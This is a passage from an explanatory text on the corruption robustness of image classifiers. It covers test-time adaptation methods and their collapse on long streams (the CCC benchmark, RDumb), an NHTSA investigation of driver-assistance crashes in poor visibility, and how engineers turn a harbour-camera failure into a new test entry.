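| Network | No adaptation | Batches of 8 pictures | Thousands of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 40.7 | 38.0 |

Updating the batch normalization statistics with even a single image lowered ResNet-50's error to 71.4. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently found that updating these statistics helps. The method needs no labels or retraining, and it adds to the benefit of augmentation.

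In these tests, though, all the pictures in a batch had the same corruption at the same severity and came from many classes. A fixed camera may instead record a thousand pictures of one ferry in fog. The new mean then reflects the ferry as well as the fog, and subtracting it may remove information the network needs to recognise the ferry.

Models with broader training may not benefit from adaptation. It lowered the error of a ResNeXt-101 pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures only from 51.7 to 51.6, and raised that of a larger version from 45.7 to 47.3. Many newer networks, including most vision transformers, have no batch normalisation to adapt.

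Results on real photographs are mixed too. In Baek and colleagues' tests with automatic exposure, three adaptation methods lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on the screen photographs from 39.2% to between 30.7% and 34.2%, but raised its accuracy on the prints from 13.1% to between 15.8% and 20.0%. None improved EfficientNet-B0, another small network, on either dataset. The port should therefore test adaptation on its own recordings, in their original order, before switching it on.

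### Collapse over long streams

Batch normalisation can start afresh with every batch, but other methods keep changing the network's weights. Tent, for example, reduces the entropy of the predictions:

$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

Entropy is low when the model is confident. For two classes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 it is 0.67, and for 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.06. Tent minimises entropy, so it makes the model more confident even when the favoured label is wrong. Over time, the errors can reinforce one another until the model gives almost every image the same few labels.

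*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested for this with the Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) benchmark. Every image has two corruptions from ImageNet-C. Over a run, one gradually gets stronger as the other fades, with severities chosen to keep an unadapted ResNet-50 at about the same accuracy. Each run has 7.5 million images, equivalent to just under three days of video at 30 frames a second.

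The table compares CCC with an older test that is a tenth as long and shows the corruptions one after another. The figures are ResNet-50's average accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Older test | CCC, easy | CCC, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 |
| Batch normalisation only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 |
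| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 |

ETA, which learns only from confident and varied predictions, does very well on the older test but fails almost completely on medium CCC. A short trial would not have revealed this failure. EATA adds a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values, which prevents collapse in ResNet-50. But with a vision transformer, EATA scored 38.5% on medium CCC, below the unadapted model's 42.0%.

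RDumb uses the same learning rule as ETA but restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 pictures, or about every 36 minutes at 30 pictures a second. It beat every other method in the table, which suggests that the more elaborate protections achieved little. Adapting only the batch normalisation also never did worse than the unadapted model, because errors could not build up.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticises RDumb's resets because accuracy drops sharply after each one and a single fixed interval is unlikely to suit every situation. It also reports collapse outside the standard corruptions, for example on paintings and other renditions of objects. Its proposed method performs about as well as RDumb without a reset interval. The drops matter for a safety system because a boat may cross the harbour just after a reset. RDumb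 is still a useful minimum standard for any new method.

An adapted model is also no longer the model that passed the robustness tests, so the developer can keep the original running alongside it, regularly test the adapted model on a fixed set of labelled images, and restore the original if accuracy falls. Adaptation should stop when the images contain too little information, because the model would then be learning from its own guesses.

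### An investigation of driving in poor visibility

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. The agency had identified four crashes in which a Tesla using the software had entered an area of poor visibility, caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of the crashes, the car killed a pedestrian.

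The agency set out to examine whether the software can detect poor visibility and respond appropriately, and whether similar crashes had occurred. In March 2026, it upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. Opening either stage does not mean the agency has found a defect.

The crashes also don't show that fog or glare was missing from Tesla's training images. The software might have trained on many images with glare and still failed because the sensor recorded only white. It might have detected the hazard but braked too late, or warned a driver who was not paying attention. More training on glare would address only some of these causes. The questions that NHTSA asked also apply to corruptions that a developer has listed and trained on, because a model can still fail on a more severe version of them.

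### Turning a failure into a new entry

If the harbour camera misses a boat one evening, the system should already have saved the raw pictures, camera settings, time, weather and model version. Without the raw pictures, the engineers may be unable to tell whether the sensor or later processing corrupted the images.

The engineers first check whether a corruption caused the failure. They find a thin film of salt on the window that scatters light from the low sun. They photograph a similar boat under the same sun, once through the salt and once after cleaning the window. If the model detects the boat in neither photograph, the salt did not cause the failure, and the engineers have to look for another cause, such as the boat's unusual shape.

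If the model finds the boat only through the clean window, the engineers add "salt film in low sun" as a new entry. They record its cause and where in the imaging process it acts, then look for related failures, such as dried mud on the same window. They write a function to simulate the salt film and check it against real pictures, as they did for spray, or they collect more pairs of photographs.

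The required range depends on how much salt builds up between cleanings and how low the sun gets in front of the camera. For salt films thicker than this range covers, the entry states how the system must respond, for example by requesting a window cleaning and alerting the harbour master. Changing the cleaning schedule may solve the problem more cheaply than retraining the model.

If the engineers retrain the model, they keep the pictures from the incident out of the training data and use them in the test. They also repeat the earlier tests, because training the model to handle salt may have made it worse in fog. The new version of the specification lists the date of the incident, the function, the range and the test results, so the next engineer can see why the entry is there.
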